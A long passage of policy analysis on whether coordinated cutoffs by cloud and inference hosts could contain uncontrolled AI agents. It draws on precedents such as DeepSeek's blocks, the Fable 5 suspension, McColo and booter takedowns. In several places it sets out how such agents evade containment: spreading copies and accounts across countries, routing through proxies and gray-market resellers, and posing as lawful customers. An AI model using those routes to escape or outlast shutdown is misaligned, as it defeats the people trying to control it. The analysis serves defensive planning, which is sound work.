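An agent on an American cloud therefore depends on two suppliers. If Amazon closes the server it runs on, the agent stops, even if DeepSeek is willing to keep selling it tokens. The American authorities don't need China's help for this, and the closure affects nobody else unless the agent has broken into a lawful customer's server.

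The agent program is easy to move because it needs so little computing power. Agents that expected trouble could keep copies in several countries, but an agent without a copy elsewhere could do nothing once its server was off. If Western hosts refuse the agents a week before the clouds act, the agents therefore have a week to move. If both act on the same day, agents that run only on those clouds will stop before they can look for a host in Beijing.

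Finding the servers that uncontrolled agents use would be difficult. A cloud provider can normally see which outside addresses a server contacts and how much data it sends, but not the text of encrypted requests. A server that contacts DeepSeek every minute might belong to an uncontrolled agent or to a company that answers customers' questions with a DeepSeek model. Records from the agents' victims or from a router could narrow the search.

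A cloud could also block all traffic between its servers and a particular host. This would stop agents on that cloud from contacting the host directly, but they could send their requests through a server elsewhere, which the cloud would have to find and block separately. The cloud's other customers would also lose access to the host.

### Italy and South Korea block DeepSeek

Two governments acted against DeepSeek soon after its chatbot became popular in January 2025. Both were worried about users' personal data.

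On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, though the chatbot reportedly still opened in a web browser.

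South Korea's regulator was gentler and got more cooperation. After it sent DeepSeek questions at the end of January, the company appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. On 15 February DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean app stores on the regulator's advice. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without proper consent, including the text of their prompts, which went to a company in the ByteDance group. DeepSeek made changes, and its app returned to the stores on 28 April.

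These measures relied mainly on the app stores, which an agent does not need because it sends its requests to DeepSeek's API. Neither government stopped people from downloading the model's weights or paying an American host for access to the same model.

The South Korean case is still evidence that DeepSeek will sometimes cooperate with a foreign regulator to keep access to a market. DeepSeek also later softened its position in Italy, where the competition authority closed a separate investigation in early January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot could give false answers.

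A government could go further and order network companies to block the host itself, by no longer translating its domain name into a numerical address or by discarding all traffic to that address. Either method would stop ordinary requests from inside the country. The block would not affect an agent whose server was abroad, and an order written for companies that sell household internet connections might not cover data centres.

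Blocking an address can also block many unrelated websites that share it. Even blocks by name sometimes go wrong. Italy gives network companies 30 minutes after a notice to block a site that shows pirated football. In October 2024 this system blocked a domain that Google Drive uses to deliver files, and many Italians could not download their own documents for several hours.

The United States has no comparable system for routine blocking. The Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill introduced in 2011, would have let courts order network companies, search engines and payment companies to cut off foreign sites that infringed copyright. Congress shelved it in January 2012 after large protests, partly over the risk to lawful sites. An emergency involving uncontrolled agents might change enough votes to pass such a law, but network companies would still need time to install and test the blocking equipment.

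### The cost to lawful customers

Measures against a whole host affect far more people than measures against an account. The same 2,000 agents would use about 4.5 trillion tokens a month. If all of those were among the 172 trillion tokens a month that Chinese-owned hosts handled through OpenRouter, and OpenRouter dropped all those hosts, it would interrupt about 37 tokens of other customers' work for every token it denied the agents.

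Many of those customers would recover quickly. OpenRouter could send requests for GLM-5.2 to any American company that hosts the model, often without the customer noticing. Customers might pay more or wait longer, since the American hosts would take on a lot of extra work at once. Those using a model hosted only by its Chinese developer would have to switch models and retest their software.

Network blocks would do wider damage, especially if they targeted the largest companies. Alibaba and Tencent sell many cloud services besides inference, such as hosting for shops and games. A careless block on Alibaba's addresses could cut off an online shop in Malaysia that had never used a language model. Blocking only the addresses that serve inference would avoid much of this, but the company could move inference to other addresses.

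Lawful customers would also object, and the government would have to take their objections seriously. An American start-up that lost its cheapest supplier would complain to its representative in Congress that it was suffering for somebody else's agents. The government could justify the block more easily if the agents were attacking hospitals than if they were merely running without an owner. It could also limit the block to a few days and lift it once the host had closed the accounts, which would give the host a reason to act quickly.

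## What customers did when earlier services were cut off

No group of hosts has yet refused an identified agent population, so the evidence on displacement comes from people who lost a service. In June 2026 an American order took two of the strongest AI models off the market overnight. The older cases, some of which were measured better, involve spam, Chinese software developers and attacks on websites.

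### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

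The Commerce Department's order of 12 June covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and it took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut everyone off because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a stricter filter. Subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it for another week, and then had to buy credits to keep using it.

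The order was abrupt but milder than a coordinated cutoff would be. Customers had had Fable 5 for only three days, and Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Customers could switch to another model by changing the model name, and keep using the same account.

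The suspension also did little to remove the ability that had worried the government. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, and all the models it named could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with a copy of Kimi could check it.

### Did Fable's customers move to GLM?

*Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post about the suspension, used OpenRouter data to argue that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of 9–15 June to 17.6 per cent in the week of 23–29 June, while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7 per cent.

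The drop in Anthropic's share overstates its loss of tokens because the total was growing. Its weekly tokens fell only 5 per cent, from 5.95 trillion to 5.63 trillion. If they hadn't fallen, its share would still have dropped to 18.6 per cent, so growth elsewhere accounts for about two of the three percentage points it lost.

The table converts the post's shares into tokens. The GLM row uses its daily figures instead, for reasons explained below.

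| Developer | 9–15 June (trillion tokens) | 23–29 June (trillion tokens) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0.4 | 2.3 | +1.9 |
| Xiaomi | 4.1 | 4.8 | +0.7 |
| OpenAI | 0.8 | 1.4 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek | 7.0 | 7.1 | Almost none |
| Google | 2.5 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Anthropic | 5.95 | 5.63 | −0.3 |
| Tencent | 3.8 | 3.4 | −0.4 |
| MiniMax | 4.5 | 3.6 | −0.9 |

GLM gained about six times as many tokens as Anthropic lost, so even if all of Anthropic's lost tokens went to GLM, about five sixths of GLM's growth came from elsewhere. MiniMax lost almost three times as many tokens as Anthropic, although no government had suspended MiniMax's models.

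The zero for GLM is a mistake. The post's daily figures show GLM-5.1, the previous version, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which would have been nearly 2 per cent of the total. The weekly figures seem to count only GLM-5.2, because its daily tokens for 16–22 June, with an estimate for one missing day, come to 4.8 per cent of that week's total, close to the 4.7 per cent the post gives.

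The total may be too small. In the week of 9–15 June, the shares of the developers in the table add up to 99.9 per cent, which leaves no room for Nvidia, Alibaba or others. OpenRouter publishes daily figures for the 50 most used models and combines the rest in one extra row, so an analyst who dropped that row would lose many small developers. Dropping it would not explain why GLM-5.1 is missing, because that model should easily have made the top 50.

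The timing is the strongest evidence against the post's conclusion. Fable 5 was unavailable from the evening of Friday 12 June. If its users had been turning to GLM, GLM's traffic should have risen that weekend. Instead, it fell to 42 billion tokens on Saturday and 36 billion on Sunday, and was still only 50 billion on Monday. Traffic jumped on Tuesday 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and by Wednesday GLM's two versions were handling 600 billion tokens a day.

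GLM-5.2 was new and popular, so its use would probably have grown quickly that week anyway. It was also much cheaper than Fable 5, at $4.40 per million output tokens against $50. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the four most used models on OpenRouter the week before were all Chinese. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that use of Chinese models there grew sevenfold between March and August.

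Some Fable users may still have waited a few days for a good alternative and then tried GLM-5.2. Z.ai courted them, posting as its share price rose by more than 30 per cent in a day that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Weekly totals cannot separate the effects of the launch and the suspension because the two came too close together.

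### Better evidence on Fable

OpenRouter's figures for Anthropic help to limit estimates of how much use it lost to other suppliers. They don't measure how much of Fable 5's use continued, because they also include use that moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. In late June, Anthropic's tokens were 5 per cent below their level in Fable 5's launch week, and about 15 per cent below the 6.6 trillion they would have reached if they had grown as fast as OpenRouter's total. But the launch week was unusually busy, and Anthropic's tokens in late June were still about 23 per cent above their level in the week before Fable 5 came out.

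Billing records are more useful because they show spending on each Anthropic model. The programmer Simon Willison cites figures from Ramp, a payment card issuer with billing data from 70,000 companies. In July, after Fable 5 had returned, Opus 4.8 still accounted for 28 per cent of these companies' spending on Anthropic models, more than any other model. Many customers were apparently content with the older and cheaper model. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, a news article from later that summer, reports that the order hurt Anthropic's revenue growth in June, but that growth then recovered.

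Most of the work probably continued, much of it on other Anthropic models, so the suspension is weak evidence about how many customers will go to a foreign supplier.

The switch from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 offers some evidence about how quickly traffic can move between models. On 17 June GLM-5.1 handled 345 billion tokens. Two days later it handled 67 billion, while GLM-5.2 handled 265 billion. Most of the traffic moved within 48 hours without anyone forcing the change, whether people changed their settings or their software switched automatically.

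### Tencent's missing 34 points

Vantage reported a much larger change between 20 and 27 November, with Tencent's share of OpenRouter traffic falling by 34.1 percentage points and its tokens falling by 81 per cent. If customers had really abandoned a host that quickly, the episode would help show where they go next.

Tencent released its new model, Hy4 flash, on 16 November and offered it free on its own WorkBuddy service. On 30 November it extended that offer to the end of the year, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元Hy4 flash限免延期至12月31日* (2026). The end of a free offer was the obvious explanation to check, since Tencent had used such offers before. OpenRouter's *Tencent* (2026) shows that a free preview of Tencent's Hy3 model was due to end on 8 May, and Willison's *tencent/Hy3* (2026) notes that the finished model was free until 21 July.

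Earlier free offers also ended without a collapse on this scale. The Hy3 preview kept its lead on OpenRouter after users had to start paying for it, and DoNews reports that weekly token use of MiniMax's M3.1 Flash fell by only about a fifth after its free period ended.

Vantage's number for 20 November also looks wrong. For an 81 per cent fall to leave 4.6 trillion tokens, Tencent's daily total must have been about 24 trillion before the fall. The next table compares that figure with weekly totals from OpenRouter's model rankings, divided by seven.

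| Week | All OpenRouter tokens, daily average | Hy4 flash on all hosts, daily average | Tencent as a host, by Vantage's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–22 November | 30 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 24 trillion (20 November) |
| 23–29 November | 36 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 4.6 trillion (27 November) |
| 30 November–6 December | 34 trillion | 1.5 trillion | No figure |

The two sets of numbers agree well for 27 November, when Vantage's shares imply a total of about 37 trillion tokens, against a weekly average of 36 trillion. For 20 November they imply 52 trillion, which would mean Tencent alone handled more than twice as many tokens that day as Hy4 flash did all week. Tencent could have been running other developers' models, but is unlikely to have done so on that scale. Without Tencent, Vantage's total for the day is about 28 trillion, close to the normal level.

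The rankings show use of Hy4 flash growing while Tencent was supposedly collapsing. Yicai Global reports 10.2 trillion tokens for the week to 22 November. *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%，是美国的11.9倍* (宋, 2026) reports 26.6 trillion for the following week, a rise of 47 per cent, and *DeepSeek，刷新纪录* (刘, 2026) reports the same total and the same rise. A 47 per cent rise implies about 18 trillion tokens in the earlier week, not 10.2 trillion, so one of the figures for that week must be wrong, but use of the model rose on either figure.

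The 34-point loss is therefore probably a counting error and not a loss of customers. Vantage takes its token counts from each host's public page on OpenRouter, so the error could have started there.

Hy4 flash lost customers a week later. *全球AI大模型周调用量回落6.75%，TOP 5中国占四席* (温, 2026) reports that its tokens fell by 60 per cent to 10.7 trillion in the week to 6 December, and describes this as an ebb after two weeks of explosive growth. Nobody had cut these customers off, and the rankings don't show where they went.

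Swings like this would make the effect of a real cutoff hard to see in the public totals. The 2,000 agents in the earlier example would use about one trillion tokens a week, while Hy4 flash lost nearly 16 trillion in one week for no dramatic reason. Officials would need records from individual accounts to tell whether those agents had moved to Chinese hosts.

### Spam after McColo

McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California. Its customers included the operators of several of the largest botnets, which they used to send spam. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that receive orders from a control server. The hijacked computers were all over the world, but many of the control servers were at McColo.

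Spammers used servers at the hosting company McColo to control hundreds of thousands of hijacked computers. Brian Krebs, then a reporter at *The Washington Post*, gave evidence of this to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and they disconnected it on 11 November 2008. The world's spam fell by about two thirds almost at once, because the hijacked computers had stopped receiving instructions.

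Google, which ran a large spam-filtering service, reported that spam was back to its earlier level by the second half of March 2009. The recovery had taken about four months.

Four days after the disconnection, McColo briefly got back online through a reseller of the Swedish network company TeliaSonera. The operators of one botnet, Rustock, used those hours to transfer control of their machines to a server in Russia. Computers in another botnet, Srizbi, had instructions to try a series of new domain names if they lost contact. The security company FireEye worked out which names came next and registered them first, but stopped after about two weeks because of the cost. Srizbi's operators then registered the next names themselves and sent new orders from a server in Estonia. Other botnets grew and took over some of the business.

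Spam fell so sharply after McColo was disconnected because the botnets' operators had concentrated their control servers at that one company and had poor backup plans. Agents that bought all their tokens through a single router would be similarly exposed. Accounts at several hosts would avoid that exposure and leave agents with less to rebuild than the spammers had.

The Srizbi botnet behaved more like uncontrolled agents than any human customer does. Its infected computers kept looking for a new controller without anyone telling them to, and FireEye could stop them from finding one only as long as it kept paying to register the domains they would try next.

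### Attack-for-hire sites after police takedowns

A booter is a website that attacks other websites for a few tens of dollars a month. The customer types in a target, and the booter floods it with traffic until it stops working. Many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured how the number of attacks changed after police and others acted against the booter market. The study used five years of records from decoy machines that looked like the computers booters misuse, and self-reported attack totals from many booters. A statistical model separated the effect of each intervention from general growth and seasonal changes in attacks.

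Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, but wider action reduced them for longer. In October 2016 HackForums closed the section where many booters advertised, and attacks worldwide stayed lower for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI seized the domains of 15 booters and prosecutors charged several people. Attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks, and the market became more concentrated afterwards.

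Later operations were larger, but their effects did not last as long. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) examines an international campaign that began in December 2022, when police seized about 50 booter domains. Attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent. Police seized 13 more domains in a second wave in May 2023, which had little measurable effect. Across all the paper's data, the reduction lasted about six weeks at most.

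The booters came back much sooner. Over half of the sites in the first wave returned under new domain names, after a median of one day. All of the sites in the second wave returned, after a median of two days. Sanctioned bulletproof hosts have also used new names to return. But the reopened booters had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than before, presumably because many customers didn't know the new address or no longer trusted the site.

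Total attacks recovered even though the reopened sites stayed quiet, so much of the activity must have gone to booters that police had missed or to new ones. When a host loses most of its customers after a police operation, those customers have therefore not necessarily stopped.

Fear also kept some people away. From late 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing while the advertisements ran, although attacks on American targets continued to rise. Police in the later campaign also set up fake booter sites to make customers wonder who ran the real ones, and some operators left the market. An uncontrolled agent might avoid a site that looked like a trap, but fear of prison would not stop it.

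### OpenAI leaves China

OpenAI never officially offered its models in mainland China, but Chinese developers used them anyway, often through a server in another country. In late June 2024, OpenAI told these developers that it would block API access from unsupported countries starting on 9 July, which gave them about two weeks to find an alternative.

Chinese companies competed for the business. Zhipu, the company behind GLM, offered 150 million free tokens and help moving software to its models. Alibaba and Baidu made similar offers. Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, so some developers could keep using the same models by switching suppliers.

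Nobody has published good figures on how much Chinese use of OpenAI's models fell, or for how long. OpenAI could see requests from Chinese addresses disappear, but a developer who began sending requests through Singapore would look the same as one who had left. The companies that offered free tokens did not say how many of their new customers had come from OpenAI, or how many stayed once they had to pay.

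The current resale market is the best evidence that demand survived. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises ChinaTalk's investigation of this market. Chinese developers buy access to American models from resellers, who use proxy servers to pass requests through accounts that look legitimate. Some resellers charge as little as 10 per cent of the official price for Claude.

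Several kinds of supplier support the resellers:

- Account farms open accounts in bulk.
- Verification services rent out phone numbers that can receive a sign-up code.
- Identity brokers provide false credentials, sometimes with biometric data from people they exploit.
- Token resellers buy up allowances that other customers haven't used.

The low prices come from free trial credits, student and corporate discounts, subscriptions shared among many users, and in some cases stolen cards. Resellers also keep their customers' requests and sell them as training data.

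Customers do not always get what they paid for. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, tested a model that a reseller sold as Gemini 2.5. It answered 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, while the real model, accessed through Google's own service, answered 84 per cent correctly. The reseller may have been sending the questions to a cheaper model.

ChinaTalk relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, so the market's size is unknown. In February 2026, Anthropic separately accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. This gives some idea of what is possible, though those companies had far more money and staff than an ordinary reseller's customers.

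The average account in that campaign handled about 670 exchanges, equivalent to 11 hours of work for an agent making one request a minute. The whole campaign's volume would supply the example population of 2,000 agents for less than six days. Supplying them for a year would take about 1.6 million accounts if each handled the same number of exchanges. Accounts may be able to handle more than this before being closed, since the companies could have spread their requests thinly to avoid notice. Even so, false accounts seem likely to get expensive if a host closes them quickly.

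### Why agents might behave differently

None of these customers could keep the same model when they changed providers. A Fable 5 user who left Anthropic, for example, had to switch to a different model and find out whether it worked as well. An agent built on an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 can rent the same model from another company, and its prompts and tools should work much as before. The copies are not always identical, because some hosts compress the parameters to save memory and a dishonest reseller could substitute a smaller model. An agent could check for this with a few test questions.

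An AI agent can also switch hosts much faster than earlier customers switched services. OpenAI's Chinese customers had to compare offers and rewrite software, and booter customers had to find a new website. An agent with accounts at several hosts can switch with its next request, though one without a second account may get stuck at a phone verification step that a human would pass in a minute.

The agents would have less choice than earlier customers about whether to look for another supplier. When Fable 5 disappeared, a customer could use Opus 4.8, wait, or do the work by hand, and a gamer who couldn't find a booter could do something else that evening. An agent that has lost its last host cannot run at all, so every agent with another way to buy tokens would presumably use it. Some of the earlier declines in use came from people who decided the service was no longer worth the trouble, as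 many of Civitai's customers did when they could no longer pay by card, but few agents would stop for that reason.

However, the hosts in the older cases wanted the displaced customers. Z.ai advertised to people who had lost Fable 5, and Zhipu gave free tokens to people who had lost OpenAI. Every booter still in business was happy to take another's customers. In a coordinated cutoff, participating hosts would look for the agents' accounts and close them. A host that had not joined might welcome the income, but it would know that other companies considered its new customers dangerous.

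A coordinated cutoff also leaves the service running for everyone else, whereas the order against Fable 5 removed the model for every customer and McColo's suppliers disconnected the whole company. American hosts would still sell GLM-5.2 to lawful customers, so an agent could try to pose as one instead of going abroad. The closest precedent is the Chinese resale market, where sellers already offer the phone numbers, accounts and identities that an agent would need.

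## How much a cutoff by Western hosts alone would achieve

Suppose every American and European host refused the agents, and every host in China and Singapore kept selling to them. Two numbers determine how much of the agents' activity would continue. Let c be the share of their tokens that the agents had been buying from the hosts that now refuse them. Let d be displacement, the share of this blocked use that moves to other hosts. The agents lose c and win back c × d, so the share of their token use that survives is:

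1 − c + cd = 1 − c(1 − d)

With c at 0.65, 35 per cent survives if nothing moves, and 87 per cent survives if four fifths of the blocked use moves.

### Choosing the two numbers

The 0.65 figure is the share of OpenRouter's September traffic that did not go to Chinese-owned hosts. It overstates what a Western cutoff would achieve, because it counts tokens from closed models and assumes every host without a listed country would join. The table also gives two lower values from the same directory and one higher value.

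| c | Basis | Survives if nothing moves | If 40% moves | If 80% moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | American and European hosts, without the big sellers of closed models | 64% | 78% | 93% |
| 0.53 | All hosts without Chinese owners, without the big sellers of closed models | 47% | 68% | 89% |
| 0.65 | All hosts without Chinese owners, all traffic | 35% | 61% | 87% |
| 0.90 | Assumed, for agents that buy almost only from American hosts | 10% | 46% | 82% |

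When displacement is high, the choice of c makes little difference. With c at 0.65 and displacement at 80 per cent, 87 per cent of the agents' token use would survive. Recruiting hosts that serve another tenth of the agents' tokens would lower survival by 2 percentage points, while reducing displacement to 70 per cent would lower it by 6.5 points. To halve the agents' token use, the authorities would have to keep displacement below 23 per cent with c at 0.65, or below 6 per cent with c at 0.53. With c at 0.36, they could not halve it even if there were no displacement.

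Nobody has measured d for a population of agents. People who lost access to earlier services switched to alternatives at very different rates, but an agent that already had a funded account with a host in Singapore would probably move all of its blocked use there.

The formula counts tokens, which are only a rough guide to harm. Agents that lost 13 per cent of their tokens could drop their least useful work and keep attacking hospitals.

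### Ten thousand agents

This example assumes 10,000 agents that each use 50 million tokens a day and pay $0.10 per million tokens. The agent in the earlier examples, which makes one request a minute, would use 50 million tokens in 16 hours.

Together the 10,000 agents would use 0.5 trillion tokens a day and pay $50,000 for them, or $5 each. That would add less than 2 per cent to OpenRouter's traffic, which averaged 30 trillion tokens a day in the week to 22 November. A year earlier, according to Yicai Global, OpenRouter carried 7.18 trillion tokens a week, or about 1 trillion a day, and the same agents would have used almost half as many tokens as all its customers combined.

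| Agents | Tokens a day each | Total a day | Compared with OpenRouter's traffic | Cost a day at $0.10 per million | Cost a day at $1.50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 75 million | 0.15 trillion | 0.5% | $15,000 | $225,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 0.5 trillion | 1.7% | $50,000 | $750,000 |
| 100,000 | 50 million | 5 trillion | 17% | $500,000 | $7.5 million |
| 1,000,000 | 50 million | 50 trillion | 167% | $5 million | $75 million |

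The higher price is roughly what Z.ai charged for GLM-5.2 in June, averaged over tokens sent and returned. The lower one is realistic for a cheaper model. ModelIndex.ai's *Hy3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists six hosts that sold Tencent's open-weight Hy3 on 23 October. Tencent was the cheapest, at $0.083 per million tokens sent and $0.33 per million returned, and AtlasCloud was the most expensive, at $0.20 and $0.80. With the token mix from the earlier examples, the average price per million tokens is 9 cents at Tencent and 22 cents at AtlasCloud. Tencent charges a quarter as much for repeated text, which could lower its average to about 3 cents for agents with very long sessions.

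A Western cutoff could even lower the agents' costs. If a router chose by price alone among the five Hy3 hosts that ModelIndex.ai tested through OpenRouter, using the inverse-square rule described earlier, Tencent would get 46 per cent of the requests and customers would pay an average of 12 cents per million tokens sent. If the other four hosts refused to serve the agents, they would pay Tencent's price of 8.3 cents per million tokens sent on all their requests.

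Prices in China have moved in both directions. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chinese developers cut their prices by as much as 99 per cent in six months. DeepSeek started a price war in May with a permanent 75 per cent discount, but added a surcharge for busy hours in June (Jiang, *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*, 2026). In August it warned of a further and possibly large increase (TechNode, *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases*, 2026). With the June surcharge, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $1.77 per million output tokens. Buying all their output at that rate would cost the 10,000 agents about $34,000 a day, plus the cost of their input. Price increases of this size would inconvenience the agents but would hardly stop them.

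### Whether the other hosts have room

With c at 0.65, a Western cutoff would block 0.325 trillion of the agents' 0.5 trillion daily tokens. The hosts that stayed open would need that much spare capacity to take on all of the blocked use.

China as a whole is short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the country had only 5 per cent as much as the United States, according to Cheung and Wang. The research group Epoch AI estimates, based on large clusters of AI chips, that the United States has about three quarters of the world's capacity and China about 15 per cent, which would put China at about 20 per cent of the American level.

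The shortage has already affected DeepSeek's users. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that some people reached a new daily limit after less than two hours in the app or on the website. Yet DeepSeek's OpenRouter traffic jumped by more than 4 trillion tokens a day in late November, about 13 times what the blocked agents would need. DeepSeek may have limited free users partly to keep room for paying ones, and the agents would be paying customers.

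Some Chinese data centres also have idle machines. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told an industry conference in November that surplus and shortage coexist. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) attributes this to mismatches between supply and demand by chip model, time of day and region. Data centres can therefore have spare capacity for inference at night even when developers are short of the chips they want for training.

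The sharp drop in traffic at StreamLake, Z.ai and SiliconFlow gives a rough measure of spare capacity. At their busiest, the three hosts together handled about 2.5 trillion more tokens a day than in their most recent figures. If all of that capacity were still available, it would cover the blocked use of about 77,000 agents, but not that of a million.

Agents that depended on one model could run out of hosting capacity much sooner. OpenRouter's customers used about 0.62 trillion tokens of Kimi K3.1 Pro a day in early November, and 10,000 agents on that model would need 80 per cent as many. On DeepSeek's most popular model, the same number of agents would need about 5 per cent as many tokens as OpenRouter's customers used. Hosts can load a different model onto their chips, but Kimi needs so much memory that only hosts with large machines could add capacity for it.

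The November chip rule may gradually shift capacity towards Western hosts. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. If American hosts rent those chips, they could win a larger share of the traffic, which would raise c. But Chinese hosts could still serve the agents from smaller clusters or Huawei chips.

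### What changing hosts costs an agent

Hosts selling the same model can provide noticeably different services. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, compared hosts of open-weight models in the last three months of 2025. They used records from AI Ping, a router with mostly Chinese customers, and tested the hosts' interfaces directly.

For popular models, most hosts charged within 5 per cent of the developer's price. Reliability varied much more. By AI Ping's standard, fewer than 0.3 per cent of replies were slow at some hosts and nearly 5 per cent at others. An agent that makes one request a minute would get about 4 slow replies a day at the former and about 72 at the latter.

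Some differences between hosts could stop an agent from working at all. Hosts set different limits on the length of a request, and an agent with a long history may exceed the limit at its new host. Of the 18 hosts in the test, an average of 12.2 accepted requests in OpenAI's format for a given model, but only 3.6 accepted Anthropic's. An agent written for Anthropic's format would therefore have far fewer hosts to choose from unless it could translate its requests. Some hosts also reported success when a request had failed and returned an empty reply, which an agent could mistake for the model's answer.

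An agent that can write software could probably fix most of these problems within hours, and a router fixes many of them for its customers. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 ran about 90 per cent faster on average on hosts chosen by AI Ping than on DeepSeek's own service. Agents that lost most of their hosts would lose some of that speed.

The researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, so they have an interest in showing that routing helps. They also did not compare the quality of the hosts' answers. ModelIndex.ai ran five simple ability tests on Hy3 at four hosts, and the model passed two at each. This is weak evidence that the hosts were selling much the same thing. For ordinary agents on a popular model, switching costs therefore look too small to keep displacement low.

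### One open host

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described what economists call a weakest-link problem, in which cooperation depends on its least willing member. In his example, the inhabitants of a low-lying island each build a section of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest section, so that section determines how well the wall protects everyone.

Hirshleifer's islanders each have a reason to keep their own section of the dike high, because a low section would flood them all. But an inference host has an incentive to leave the agreement, because a host that leaves gains the agents' business, while the damage may fall on companies in another country.

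Suppose ten hosts outside the West each decide separately whether to join the cutoff, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten join is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one stays open is 65 per cent. If two governments decide for all ten hosts instead, and each government separately has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that any host stays open is 19 per cent.

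| Chance that each decision-maker refuses | At least one host open, ten hosts deciding | At least one host open, two governments deciding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 40% | 10% |
| 10% | 65% | 19% |
| 30% | 97% | 51% |

The calculation assumes that each host decides independently. In practice, Chinese hosts would watch Beijing and one another, so their decisions would tend to go the same way. If all ten made the same choice, the chance of an open host would be 10 per cent. The chance of refusal is also a guess, and for Beijing it would depend heavily on whose systems the agents were attacking. If China had a 50 per cent chance of refusing and Singapore a 90 per cent chance, the agents would have a 55 per cent chance of finding an open host.

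The number of hosts may also be higher than ten. AI Ping listed 29 in late 2025, and 24 of them offered at least one DeepSeek model. If all 29 decided separately and each had a 10 per cent chance of refusing to join a cutoff, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one kept selling. Even the 46 American hosts in OpenRouter's directory could not be relied on to act together voluntarily, because a 1 per cent chance of refusal each would leave a 37 per cent chance that at least one kept selling. A government order would do much more to close such gaps than further persuasion.

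An open host can serve only as many agents as its chips allow. If the last open host had room for 0.1 trillion tokens a day, it could supply at most a fifth of what the 10,000 agents need. A small host that refuses to join the cutoff is therefore much less of a problem than Alibaba or Tencent refusing would be.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar distinction. Barnett thinks governments might manage a few uncooperative states with diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, but not if those states had enough untracked AI chips. China has far too many chips to count as a minor exception. The paper is mostly about preventing dangerous models from being trained, and Barnett argues that stopping people from running such a model would be much harder, because training may take 10,000 chips or more while running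 the result takes only a few.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is more pessimistic. It concludes that once a self-copying population is loose, no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere, because no authority can bring all the necessary parties together. That is true of hidden servers and private machines. But the American and Chinese governments could together reach most of the hosted supply that OpenRouter lists, so for large models the main difficulty is that the two governments might not agree.

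### Time gained by acting first

A cutoff that most agents survive could still delay them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) includes denying computing power among the ways to contain AI systems that nobody controls. Under its definition, contained agents may survive, but they can no longer operate freely while the authorities work on removing them. A cutoff that 87 per cent of agents survive would not contain them in this sense.

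Gruetzemacher acknowledges that such measures assume the agents depend on infrastructure the authorities can control. That assumption fails for American authorities acting alone if the agents have accounts at Chinese hosts. But the paper also describes an early period, just after a capable system escapes, when it has no backup infrastructure. Such agents might buy 95 per cent of their tokens from Western hosts and be able to move only a tenth of the blocked use elsewhere. By the formula, they would then keep about 15 per cent of their tokens.

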